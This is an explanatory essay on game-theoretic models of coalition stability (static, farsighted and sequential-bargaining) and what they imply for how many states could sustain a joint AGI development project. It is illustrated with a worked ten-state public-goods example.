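# Farsighted and dynamic models of coalition formation, and how large a joint AGI project could be

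## Joint AGI projects and the standard test of a stable coalition

Coalition formation is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It studies which players will agree to act together and whether their agreement will last. Economists have applied it to price-fixing cartels, customs unions and research consortia, and since the early 1990s to treaties on climate and pollution. It is also relevant to the newer idea that several states might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together.

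Definitions of AGI differ. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a demanding one, a system or collection of systems that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A joint AGI project is a programme to develop AGI in which several governments share the cost and oversight. It remains a proposal, though governments have started to set up looser bodies. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose stated aims are cooperation and global governance. Two months later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced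 AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

### Why membership is voluntary

Nobody can make a state join such a body or stay in it. A court can force a company to honour a contract, but no court has that power over states. Barrett (1995) explains in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, that an injured state can take the offender to the International Court of Justice, but the offender need not appear, and nobody can force it to accept a punishment if it loses. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, note that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member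 must find it in its own interest to stay.

A joint AGI project would face the same difficulty. Members would put in money and probably also give up some freedom to train powerful systems on their own. Critics of AI agreements have doubted that states would keep to such terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on security features built into AI chips, describes a worry that members would have too great an incentive to defect and gain an advantage in the race.

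Economists have a standard way of working out how many states would join a joint AGI project and stay in it. They call the members of a treaty or project a coalition, meaning a group of states that act as one on the agreed matter. A coalition of every state in the model is called the grand coalition.

### The two-stage game and the static test

The usual model has two stages. First, all states decide simultaneously, without consulting each other, whether to join. Then each state's contribution is chosen, such as how much it will cut pollution. The members choose as a single player to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Analysts solve the game backwards. They work out the payoffs to members and outsiders for every coalition size, then find the sizes at which no state would want to change its first-stage decision.

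With identical states, two numbers are enough for each size. Let M(s) be what each member earns when the coalition has s members, and O(s) what each outsider earns. The coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

M(s) ≥ O(s − 1)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

O(s) ≥ M(s + 1)

A coalition that meets both conditions passes the static test.

The two inequalities come from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel, hold back output and raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without holding back, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, whose promoter gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact,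 except participation". The paper shows that some cartels can still hold together when the number of firms is finite, because a member that leaves also pushes the price down. In a small enough cartel, it loses more from the lower price than it gains from no longer holding back output.

They prove that some stable size always exists by starting with a cartel of one, which is internally stable because its only member has nothing to leave. If no outsider wants to join, that cartel is stable. If one does, a cartel of two must be internally stable, because a member who left would lose what it gained by joining. The same argument applies at two, three and so on, until the cartel reaches a size that no outsider wants to join or includes every firm. In the one industry they worked through numerically, the stable cartel had three members whenever there were at least four firms.

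Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, applied the test to pollution treaties. They also required coalitions to be profitable, meaning that each member must do at least as well as it would if no states cooperated. Coalitions that met both requirements existed but tended to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar result with two different models, and found that when many countries shared the resource, treaties could achieve little more than no cooperation at all.

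### The ten-state example

A version of Barrett's model with simple numbers shows where the small coalitions come from. Ten identical states can each contribute an amount q to a public good, something that benefits all of them whether they paid for it or not. Each state receives the total of all contributions, Q, and bears a cost of q²/2 for its own:

payoff = Q − q²/2

An outsider gains 1 from each unit it contributes, and its marginal cost is q, so it contributes q = 1. Each unit from a member of a coalition of s states brings a benefit of 1 to every member. The coalition counts all s of these benefits, so each member contributes s. Members of a coalition of three contribute 3 each, and in the grand coalition every state contributes 10.

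With n states in all, total contributions are s² from the members plus n − s from the outsiders. Subtracting each state's own cost gives

M(s) = n − s + s²/2

O(s) = n − s + s² − 1/2

The payoffs for ten states follow. They are those in the FAO report's own worked example, divided by 400.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member's gain from leaving | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
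| 1 (no coalition) | 9.5 | 9.5 | – | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 185 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 | 235 |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 7.5 | 290 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 12 | 347 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 17.5 | 403 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 | 455 |
| 10 (grand coalition) | 50 | – | 31.5 | 500 |

Consider a member that leaves a coalition of s. It cuts its contribution from s to 1, which saves it (s² − 1)/2. The total falls by s − 1 because of its own cut, and by another s − 1 because each remaining member now has one partner fewer to care about and contributes one unit less. The leaver's net gain is

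(s² − 1)/2 − 2(s − 1) = (s − 1)(s − 3)/2

This is positive whenever s is greater than 3. It does not depend on the number of states, n, so the answer would be the same for 20 states or 200. A state that leaves the grand coalition saves 49.5 in costs and gives up 18 in benefits. For a state that leaves a coalition of three, the saving and the loss are both 4.

Coalitions of two and three members both pass the test as written, because a third state earns 11.5 whether it joins or not. Barrett assumed that a state joins if it would earn the same either way, which gives a stable coalition of three.

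A coalition of three achieves little. It raises the combined payoff from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500, so it secures about 12 per cent of the possible gain. All ten states would be far better off in the grand coalition, where each would get 50, than in the stable one, where members get 11.5 and outsiders 15.5. Members are deterred from leaving only because the others would then cut their contributions, and that cut is too small to hold a larger coalition together. It is credible, though, because contributing less would then be best for the remaining members.

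The example does not determine which three states sign, and each state would rather be one of the seven outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. Barrett conceded that it was not obvious how identical countries would reach the equilibrium, but thought that differences between them would help, since those with the most to gain would volunteer.

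Payments cannot easily enlarge the coalition either. Suppose the three members offer to pay a fourth state to join. The newcomer would earn 14 inside and 15.5 outside, so it needs 1.5. Each of the three would gain 2.5 from its entry, so each could pay 0.5. But each would then have 13.5, and could get 15.5 by leaving. The payment therefore works only if the original three have committed to stay. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found more generally that transfers can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

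### How general the result is

The size of a stable coalition depends on the model's benefit and cost functions, and the FAO report sets out four versions. One gives three members (two if only two countries exist), another always gives two, and a third gives none. The fourth allows anything from none to every country, depending on the parameter values. With many countries, however, it gives a large coalition only if full cooperation would achieve hardly more than no cooperation. In *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002) solved the main model in the literature analytically and found that a stable coalition has two, three or four signatories whenever there are at least five countries.

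*Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, a later paper by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, explains why large coalitions and large gains rarely go together. In its model, countries choose their emissions and their clean-up efforts separately, and the coalition moves first. As clean-up gets cheaper, outsiders respond more strongly to what the coalition does, and bigger coalitions become stable. But each country would then do most of the same clean-up alone, so the treaty adds very little.

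All of these models treat states as identical, which fits AGI badly because a few countries hold most of the relevant talent and chip-making capacity. When states differ, how they divide the gains also matters. *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009) gives an example with four unequal players in which no coalition passes the static test under two well-known rules for dividing the proceeds. Changing the bargaining weights in one of those rules produced a stable coalition. So the guarantee that d'Aspremont and colleagues proved for identical firms does not extend to unequal states, and "about three" is a poor forecast for any real project. The free-riding argument is more reliable, provided that outsiders do benefit from what the members do.

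### Who gains when the coalition grows

In the ten-state example, an outsider's payoff rises from 9.5 with no coalition to 81.5 when the other nine have joined. Economists call this effect a positive spillover, or positive externality: outsiders gain as the coalition grows. Eyckmans and Finus define it as the case where, when one more player joins, no remaining outsider is worse off and at least one is better off. With a negative spillover, outsiders lose as the coalition grows. For example, a customs union, whose members drop tariffs among themselves and keep a common tariff against everyone else, may harm the countries outside it, and each new member can harm them further.

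The static test's prediction depends largely on whether spillovers are positive or negative. Positive spillovers tempt states to stay out, so stable coalitions tend to be small. When spillovers are negative, staying out leaves a state worse off, so outsiders want to join and the grand coalition is typically stable. The small-coalition result therefore applies to positive spillovers, not to every project that states might undertake together.

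A joint AGI project could produce both kinds. If it slowed a dangerous race, or made the resulting system less likely to escape control, states that had contributed nothing would be safer too, as with a pollution treaty. But AGI may also give military and economic power to those who hold it. Forethought argues that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would be largely excluded from its control and benefits, and at worst would risk "total disempowerment". The ten-state example doesn't fit states with that fear, because for them the danger is being left out of a powerful coalition.

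Research cooperation falls in between, because members learn from one another and some of the knowledge leaks out. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* finds that when much of the knowledge leaks, free-riding usually prevents firms from forming an industry-wide research consortium, although that would be best for society. A joint AGI project that kept its discoveries secret would give others less reason to stay out.

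### Who may join

Membership rules also affect which coalitions are stable. The static test assumes open membership, where any state may join at will, so external stability depends only on whether an outsider wants to join. Under exclusive membership, the existing members must also consent.

Requiring members' consent to admit a newcomer would make no difference in the ten-state example. A newcomer to a coalition of s states raises each existing member's payoff by s − 1/2, so the members would welcome everyone. Consent matters when members share an advantage that shrinks as more states acquire it. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) describe a pollution treaty tied to joint research. The research gives members better technology than their rivals, but each new member leaves fewer rivals to outcompete. Past a certain size, the members do better by refusing new entrants, which results in three groups: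 states inside, states that would like to join but may not, and states that prefer to stay out. An AGI project that offered its members a commercial or military lead could easily end up with all three.

Exclusive rules can also help cooperation. *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2003) compares six sets of rules, two open or partly open and four exclusive, with different degrees of unanimity. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) finds that, with positive spillovers, agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive membership, and easier still when forming a coalition takes more consensus. Both papers compare whole coalition structures, which list every coalition and every state acting alone, while the static test allows only one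 coalition at a time. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) report that when countries in a simple climate model can sign rival agreements, several coalitions generally form and the grand coalition never does. For AGI, the counterpart would be competing blocs, each with its own project.

### The assumption that nobody else moves

The static test also assumes that when one state leaves, the others stay. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) list this assumption among their premises. In the ten-state example, a state in the grand coalition earns 50 and would earn 81.5 by leaving if the other nine stayed. But each of the nine could then raise its payoff from 41.5 to 65.5 by leaving too. The first state therefore bases its decision on a coalition that is unstable by the same test.

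Economists call this way of judging a move myopic. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, define it as looking only at the immediate outcome and expecting no further reaction. To produce the figure of 81.5, the static test must also assume that the remaining members stay together. In the paper's model, when some members leave a coalition, those left behind end up on their own. Under that rule, a state would get 9.5 by leaving the grand coalition, so it would stay.

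*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens 1997) contrasts the pessimistic thesis of "small stable coalitions" with a rival school's optimistic thesis, in which the grand coalition is stable. Grabisch and colleagues explain that the optimistic conclusion depends on assuming that any departure destroys the whole agreement. That assumption is also hard to believe, because if nine states broke up their coalition to punish the tenth for leaving, each would cut its own payoff from 41.5 to 9.5.

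Both schools therefore fix the reaction in advance, although it should depend on what the remaining states would want to do. *Stable Coalitions* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2002) examines how the size of stable coalitions depends on such assumptions, including what players expect of one another and whether they move together or in turn. Three departures from the static test matter most for a joint AGI project. The first is foresight, which means that a state judges an exit or entry by where the chain of responses will end. Grabisch and colleagues place this between the optimism of expecting no reaction and the pessimism of expecting collapse. The second is that coalitions form one after another. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001), which uses the same payoffs as the ten-state example, each group that forms correctly predicts what the remaining states will do. The third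 is that states can renegotiate after an agreement has begun, so payoffs along the way count as well as the final one. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) treats the problem as a dynamic process of nested binding agreements.

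## Farsighted stability: counting the reactions to an exit

A farsighted model must derive the reaction to an exit instead of assuming it, and the reasoning soon becomes circular. A state considering leaving needs to know which smaller coalition would last. That depends on whether the smaller coalition's own members would leave, which raises the same question about an even smaller one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, dealt with a similar circularity in 1944 by judging outcomes as a set instead of one by one.

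### From stable sets to chains of moves

In their theory, one outcome dominates another if some group of players can bring about the first and everyone in the group prefers it to the second. A set of outcomes is stable if no outcome in the set dominates another in the set (internal stability) and every outcome outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it (external stability). The static test's conditions are named after these, but here they apply to a whole set of outcomes.

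Suppose that the ten states of the worked example join or leave one at a time, and that an outcome is the size of the coalition. A coalition of three is in the stable set because no state would gain by joining or leaving it. A coalition of four is not, because a member can raise its payoff from 14 to 15.5 by leaving. A member of a coalition of five would also gain by leaving, but the gain would not last because the remaining coalition of four is outside the set, so five is in the set. The alternation continues for larger coalitions, and the stable set is 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

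Harsanyi (1974), in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition*, objected that this definition neglects "the destabilizing effect of indirect dominance relations". In the coalition of seven, for example, each member earns 27.5. A member that leaves earns 39.5 until a second member leaves and the coalition drops to five, and then it earns 29.5. The original definition counts seven as stable because the 39.5 would not last, but the first member to leave should still do so, because 29.5 is more than 27.5. As Ray and Vohra (2015) explain in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, the first move may only be a ruse to bring about the second. The original reasoning is sound for the coalition of five, because a member that left would end up outside a coalition of three with 15.5, less than the 17.5 it earns by staying.

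Harsanyi therefore proposed a different kind of dominance. In the version later authors use, an outcome z indirectly dominates an outcome x if a chain of moves leads from x to z, some state or group can make each move, and everyone who moves prefers z to the outcome in place when they move. What they earn between their move and z does not count. A coalition of five indirectly dominates a coalition of seven because the first member to leave prefers 29.5 to 27.5, and the second, which has 22 by then, also prefers 29.5.

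### Hopeful and fearful movers

A farsighted stable set is a stable set with indirect dominance in place of ordinary dominance. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply this to the simplest model of free-riding. Two players each get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the players move one at a time, the farsighted stable set contains mutual cooperation, because a player who defected would get 5 only until the other defected too, leaving both with 1. The set also contains mutual defection, because if one player switched to cooperation, the other would get 5 and would drop to 4 by following. If the players can switch together, only mutual cooperation remains in the set.

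Chwe (1994), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, introduced a more cautious concept, the largest consistent set, for groups that form freely, act in public and cannot sign binding contracts. A set is consistent if it contains exactly those outcomes from which every possible move is risky. A move is risky if it could lead, at once or after further moves, to an outcome in the set that at least one of the movers likes no better than the starting point. The largest consistent set contains all other consistent sets. Under Chwe's concept, a state stays if any chain of moves after its exit would end in an outcome it likes no better, even if another chain would reward it, which is enough to make it leave when stability is judged by a farsighted stable set.

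An example from Ray and Vohra's later work, restated here in terms of states, shows how the farsighted stable set differs from Chwe's largest consistent set. A and B have an agreement worth 1 to each. A can cancel it, which leaves both with nothing until B picks one of two replacements. One gives each of them 10, and the other gives B 20 and A nothing. The farsighted stable set excludes the original agreement, because A might cancel it in the hope of 10. The largest consistent set includes it, because A might end up with nothing. This is the sensible answer, since B would take the 20. But Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, show that the largest consistent set would still include the original agreement if B preferred the equal replacement, even though A could then safely cancel.

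Caution also makes predictions less precise. When Suzuki and Muto let the two players choose among many degrees of cooperation, the largest consistent set included every outcome that gave each player at least what it could secure alone, and they concluded that the set was not useful for prediction.

### The ten-state example, one move at a time

Karp and Zhao (2006), in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, give a procedure for finding the farsighted stable sizes when identical states move individually. It starts with the smallest stable size. Each later one is the smallest larger coalition in which a member does at least as well as an outsider does at the previous stable size. This step repeats until there are no more states to add.

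In the ten-state example, a lone state gains by joining another, so the smallest stable size is two. The rest follow from the payoffs.

| Members | Each member earns | A leaver would end up with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 (no coalition) | stable |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 (outside 2) | stable, by a tie |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 (outside 3) | falls to 3 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 15.5 (outside 3) | stable |
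| 6 | 22 | 29.5 (outside 5) | falls to 5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 29.5 (outside 5) | falls to 5 |
| 8 | 34 | 29.5 (outside 5) | stable |
| 9 | 41.5 | 65.5 (outside 8) | falls to 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 65.5 (outside 8) | falls to 8 |

The stable sizes are 2, 3, 5 and 8. If a state joins whenever it would earn the same either way, as Barrett assumed, size 2 is no longer stable. Chwe's more cautious concept gives the same four sizes here.

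In a coalition of eight, each member earns 34. By the static test, a member should leave, because it would earn 51.5 if the other seven stayed. But each of those seven would then earn 27.5 and could get 29.5 outside a coalition of five, so a second state leaves, and then a third. The exits stop at five members, and the first state to leave ends up with 29.5 instead of 34, so a state that foresees this stays.

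The grand coalition is not stable. If one state leaves, a second follows, and the exits then stop because the remaining coalition of eight is stable. The eight go on contributing, so both leavers earn 65.5 instead of 50. The prospect of further exits deters a state from leaving only if the next stable size is far enough below the current one. A coalition of eight still secures 76 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 12 per cent for the three-member coalition that is stable under the static test.

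The chain of exits can also continue until no members remain. In one case that Karp and Zhao consider, each member of a climate treaty cuts one unit of pollution, which is worth 1 to every state. If the cut costs the member 4.4, five members earn 0.6 each. A member that left while the others kept cutting would earn 4, so the treaty fails the static test. But the remaining four would each lose 0.4, so they would leave too, and the first leaver would end up with nothing. A joint AGI project could resemble this case if it had large fixed costs and needed a minimum number of paying members.

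This kind of deterrence works only if a state that leaves is harmed by the exits that follow. In the ten-state example it is, because outsiders benefit from a large coalition. But a state that left a joint AGI project because it feared the project's power would benefit from further exits, since each one would weaken the project. Foreseeing those exits would give it another reason to leave. The result for pollution treaties therefore applies to a joint project's positive spillovers, but not to its negative ones.

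The outcome also depends on where the states start. Karp and Zhao observe that under single moves an agreement can unravel but cannot be built up. If the ten states begin in the grand coalition, it shrinks to eight members, whereas if they begin with no coalition, they form one of only two or three. When the coalition has five members, an outsider earning 29.5 might join in the hope that it will grow to eight and pay 34. But with six members, the next outsider would already earn 39.5 and would not join, so the coalition would stop growing.

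### When several states can move together

If groups of states can join or leave at the same time, three outsiders to a coalition of five can enter together. Each then gets 34 instead of 29.5, and none has to rely on the others to follow. They don't need a binding agreement to remain, because each has a reason to stay in a coalition of eight. An accession treaty that took effect only when all three had ratified it would be enough to coordinate their entry.

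This explains why two papers by the economists Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis reach different results. *International Environmental Agreements—The Role of Foresight* (2018) lets countries move only one at a time, and identifies conditions under which there is a unique set of farsighted stable agreements. These agreements can be much larger than those in earlier models, but they are not always Pareto efficient, which means that some other outcome may leave at least one country better off and none worse off. In the coalition of five, for example, members earn 17.5 each and outsiders 29.5. All ten countries would prefer the grand coalition, where each earns 50, but no single country can start the move to it. *International environmental agreements: coordinated action under foresight* (2015) lets groups of countries join or leave together, and the stable agreements are then always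 efficient.

Efficiency in this sense is a weak standard. The coalition of eight meets it because the two outsiders earn 65.5 each and would lose by joining, even though all ten states together earn only 403 and the grand coalition would produce 500. If states could make binding payments, the grand coalition could give the two outsiders the same 65.5 each and still leave about 46 for each of the other eight, who now get 34.

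The number of sizes that remain stable under joint moves depends on which chains of moves the model allows. Karp and Zhao find only one, the largest of the single-move sizes, which is eight in the ten-state example. *Farsighted coalitional stability of price leadership cartel* (Kamijo and Muto, 2008) studies payoffs with the same pattern and finds that any Pareto-efficient coalition, including the grand coalition, is a farsighted stable set by itself. In the ten-state example, a coalition of fewer than ten states is efficient if its outsiders earn more than 50, so sizes seven, eight and nine qualify along with the grand coalition.

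The two answers differ because Karp and Zhao rule out cycles and therefore consider only chains made up entirely of exits or entirely of entries. Kamijo and Muto also allow a coalition to break up so that a different one can form. Suppose eight of ten states are members, receive 34 each, and want the grand coalition. They dissolve their agreement, which drops every state to 9.5, and then all ten sign a new one worth 50 each. The two free-riders end up 15.5 worse off than at the start, but their consent is needed only once they are at 9.5, when 50 is an improvement. Each step meets the definition of indirect dominance.

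This would be a drastic way to bargain, because the eight would give up a working agreement and trust that the other two would not stay out again. In a joint AGI project, they would also give up common oversight during the interval, when a race could restart. Chwe's cautious concept allows for a break-up that goes wrong, but it gives a less precise answer, since by Kamijo and Muto's formula it retains every size from five to ten.

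### Writing the reaction into the treaty

Masoudi (2022), in *Designed to be stable*, proposes settling the reaction to an exit in advance. Before anyone signs, an agency with no enforcement power publishes a schedule of what members will emit at every possible treaty size. If all countries sign, they emit the amount that is best for them jointly. If one stays out, the others increase their emissions just enough that the outsider earns what it would have earned as a member. The agency sets emissions for each smaller treaty in the same way. Masoudi calls this the "farsighted rule" and proves that it makes the grand coalition pass the static test.

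The rule works only if the remaining members would carry it out. In Masoudi's example with seven countries, each earns 18.24 in the full treaty. If one leaves and the other six then choose the emissions that suit them best, the leaver earns 19.15 and the six earn 17.86 each. If the six follow the rule instead, the leaver earns 18.24, the same as in the full treaty, but the six earn only 17.69 each. Punishing the exit lowers each remaining member's payoff by about 0.18. Masoudi also proves that, in any treaty that leaves out at least one country, members never do better by following the rule than by choosing their emissions freely as a group that moves first.

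Masoudi still considers the punishment credible because the alternative is a treaty that free-riding will break up. This is a good reason to announce the rule, but a weaker one to apply it after a country has left, when all six remaining countries would gain immediately from lower emissions. Their choice would depend on what they expect to happen next. Without the punishment, two more countries would leave, because they would earn 17.88 outside a treaty of four. Those two would do better than under the rule, but the four left behind would do worse, earning 17.22, so the six would disagree about whether to punish.

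The example may not need the rule. Applying Karp and Zhao's procedure to Masoudi's ordinary payoffs gives stable sizes of two, four and seven. A country that left the full treaty would set off two more exits and end up with 17.88 instead of 18.24, so foresight alone would keep all seven in. But this depends on a thin margin, because a member of the remaining treaty of six gains only 0.02 by joining the exits that shrink it to four. If the six gave up that gain and stayed together, the first country to leave would keep 19.15, more than the 18.24 it got in the full treaty.

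Members of a joint AGI project might be able to punish an exit with less harm to themselves than members of a climate treaty can. If they responded by dropping their own safety limits, they would harm themselves, as the countries in Masoudi's model do by polluting more. But if they cut the leaver off from shared models or computing power, they would lose little beyond its contribution, so the threat would be more credible. However, a state that could soon build its own system would have less to lose from being cut off.

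### How far to trust the answer

Foresight does not yield one number. With single moves, four different sizes are stable in the ten-state example, and only the history of the negotiations determines which one the states reach. The answer also jumps as the number of states changes. If t is a stable size, the next one is the smallest s for which

(s − 1)² ≥ 2t(t − 1)

This gives stable coalition sizes of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 26 and so on, whatever the total number of states. A group of eight states could therefore sustain full cooperation. With nine, ten or eleven states, the largest stable coalition still has eight members. With twelve, all the states stay in again, and the share of the possible gain they can secure rises from 66 to 100 per cent.

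Such jumps would be awkward for a joint AGI project, which might have only a handful of important members, because admitting one more state could make a stable grand coalition unstable. The exact numbers are no better a forecast than the static test's three, since they rest on the same cost function and the same identical states. But throughout the example, the largest stable coalition contains at least 70 per cent of the states. Foresight can also help in small groups. Mariotti and Ecchia (1997), in *The Stability of International Environmental Coalitions with Farsighted Countries*, found scope for self-enforcing cooperation in several kinds of three-country situation. Osmani (2011), in *Toward Farsightedly Stable International Environmental Agreements*, dropped the assumption of identical states and applied farsighted stability to sixteen world regions.

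A more basic objection is that indirect dominance requires each mover to gain by the end of the chain, but not to make its best move. State A could therefore cancel its agreement with B because it expects the equal replacement, even though B would do better with the other replacement. Dutta and Vohra add that the farsighted stable set may rest on inconsistent forecasts. One state may abandon an agreement because it expects the resulting deadlock to end one way, while another abandons a different agreement because it expects the same deadlock to end another way.

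In the ten-state example with single moves, a leaver cannot pick a favourable continuation, because exits from each unstable size lead to only one stable size. But there is a related problem, because the definition treats outsiders as short-sighted. When one of eight members leaves, it assumes that no outsider will join to restore the coalition, since outsiders to a coalition of seven earn 51.5 and a member of eight earns 34. Yet if nobody joins, the coalition falls to five and the outsiders earn only 29.5, so an outsider who looks ahead should prefer to join.

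That undermines the coalition of eight. A member might now leave because it expects another state to take its place, which would give it 65.5. After its exit, three states would be outside, and each would want one of the other two to join. This is the game of chicken again, and the stability of eight depends on which state the others expect to give way. Karp and Zhao encountered a similar cycle, in which one state withdraws and another replaces it, and had to assume that states would find some way to break it.

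Game theorists have tried to repair the concept in several ways. Ray and Vohra's 2015 paper addresses a flaw in Harsanyi's version, in which a group that moved could also dictate how everyone else divided their payoffs. When they restrict each group to its own affairs, the divisions that survive are closely related to the core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by acting alone. Harsanyi's version had excluded every division well inside the core. The ten-state example avoids the issue because the size of the coalition fixes every payoff. The restriction would matter in a joint AGI project, because members would bargain over access and profits.

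To fix this, Dutta and Vohra require all players to share one expectation, for every position, about who will move next and where. This expectation cannot depend on how the players reached the position, and whoever moves must have no better move available. In the agreement between A and B, everyone then expects B to take the 20, so A keeps to the agreement. In some games, no set of outcomes meets these requirements. They give a three-player example in which, from every outcome, some pair gains by moving to another.

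Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, allow for intervention by other groups. Their test, the strictest of all, requires that no group can gain by changing course at any point, whether or not it was due to move. The single-move solution of the ten-state example fails this test because an outsider gains by stepping in at state seven. Ray and Vohra prove that many farsighted stable sets pass, provided they have two properties that are fairly easy to check. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma in the proof and supplied an extra condition under which the lemma holds. The theorem also covers only games in which a group's payoff does not depend on what outsiders do, so it does not directly apply to pollution or AGI.

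A narrower result of Dutta and Vohra's does apply to the ten-state example with joint moves. They prove that a farsighted stable set with only one possible set of payoffs always meets their requirements, because if everyone expects every path to lead back to the same outcome, no mover can hope for a better one. Each of Kamijo and Muto's efficient coalitions therefore meets the requirements. The grand coalition does, but so does every group of seven, eight or nine states, for a total of 176 candidates. Each is stable if the ten states expect it, and foresight does not determine which one they expect.

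## Sequential accession: when states join one after another

Bargaining models specify who may propose what, and when, which narrows the range of coalitions that foresight alone leaves possible. They start with no agreement and track states as they sign.

### Proposals, answers and binding coalitions

*Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) models bargaining among players who move in a fixed order. One player proposes a coalition that includes itself, and the other proposed members accept or refuse in turn. If they all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the bargaining, which continues among the remaining players. If one refuses, that player makes the next proposal. Once formed, a coalition cannot admit new members, lose old ones or break up. Payoffs depend on the whole coalition structure, so a player weighing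 an offer has to predict how the remaining players will group themselves.

When the players are identical, only the sizes of the coalitions matter. Bloch shows that the procedure then usually gives the same result as a much simpler game, in which a player picks a size, that many players form a coalition, and the next remaining player does the same. The two games match if players in earlier coalitions do better than players in later ones. Otherwise, a player might refuse an early invitation, hoping to do better in a later coalition.

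Bloch fixes in advance how members divide their gains. *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) lets the proposer also offer a division, which may depend on which other coalitions form. A refusal causes delay, and each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

They give two examples with three players. In the first, three firms can form a cartel that earns 36 (scaled to whole numbers), or 12 each. A firm that left would earn 16 if the other two stayed together. But those two would share only 16, so at least one would get 8 or less and could earn 9 by breaking away. All three would then earn 9, so a firm that looks ahead stays in the cartel. In the second, the players provide a public good and each gets 1 if all cooperate. If one leaves, it gets 2 and the other two get 0.25 each. Those two would get nothing if they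 split up, so they stay together and the leaver keeps its 2.

### Solving for ten states

A state that thinks of staying out therefore needs to know whether the others would hold together without it. Ray and Vohra's 2001 paper answers this for any number of states, using the payoffs of the ten-state example. Several coalitions can now form. As before, a coalition of s states contributes s² in total, so each of its members earns

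(the sum of the squares of all coalition sizes) − s²/2

Coalitions that have already formed add the same amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the remaining states do. If eight states remain, they therefore bargain exactly as they would if they were the only states in the world, so one can solve the problem for two states first and then for successively larger numbers.

Two states earn 2 each together and 1.5 each apart, so they sign. With three states, one that stays out can rely on the other two to sign, and it earns 4.5. It would earn the same in a coalition of three, and Ray and Vohra assume that a tie goes to the larger coalition, so all three sign. With four, a state that stays out can rely on the other three to sign and earns 9.5, more than the 8 it would earn if all four signed, so one stays out. With five, a state that stayed out alone would earn only 10.5, because the other four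 would split into one and three. Two states that formed a pair would earn 11 each, because the other three would sign together. All five sign, since each then earns 12.5.

| States | Each earns if all join | Best alternative for the first to move | They would earn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | one stays out | 1.5 | all join |
| 3 | 4.5 | one stays out | 4.5 | all join, by a tie |
| 4 | 8 | one stays out | 9.5 | 3 and 1 |
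| 5 | 12.5 | two form a pair | 11 | all join |
| 6 | 18 | one stays out | 25.5 | 5 and 1 |
| 7 | 24.5 | two form a pair | 27 | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | 32 | three form a group | 29.5 | all join |
| 9 | 40.5 | one stays out | 64.5 | 8 and 1 |
| 10 | 50 | two form a pair | 66 | 8 and 2 |

All the states join when there are 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 of them. The next such numbers are 13 and 20.

Ten states split into a pair and a coalition of eight. The first state to move invites one partner, which accepts because refusing would only let it make the same offer to someone else. The other eight then have no better option than to sign together, for a payoff of 36 each. If three of them formed a separate group, those three would get 33.5 each. The two states in the pair get 66 each.

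The first state takes a partner because a second state would stay out anyway. If the first state committed to acting alone, one of the remaining nine would also decline before the last eight signed, and the two outsiders would earn 65.5 each. As a pair, each takes account of the other's benefit and contributes 2 instead of 1, which raises both payoffs to 66. Adding a third partner would lower their payoffs to 33.5 each, because the remaining seven states would split into groups of five and two.

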